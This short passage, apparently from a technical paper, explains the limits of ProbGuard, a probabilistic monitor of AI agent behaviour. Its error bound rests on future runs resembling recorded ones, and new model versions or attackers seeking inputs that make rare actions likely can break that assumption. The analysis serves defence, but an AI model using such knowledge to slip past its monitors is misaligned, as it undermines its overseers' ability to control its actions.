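ProbGuard has a mathematical bound on its error that depends on the number of recorded runs. Such bounds assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. A new version of the language model can break this assumption, and so can an attacker who looks for inputs that make a rare action likely. The permissive model still covers the attacker's inputs if they lead to actions in the model, but it cannot distinguish an agent that fails once in a million runs from one that fails often.
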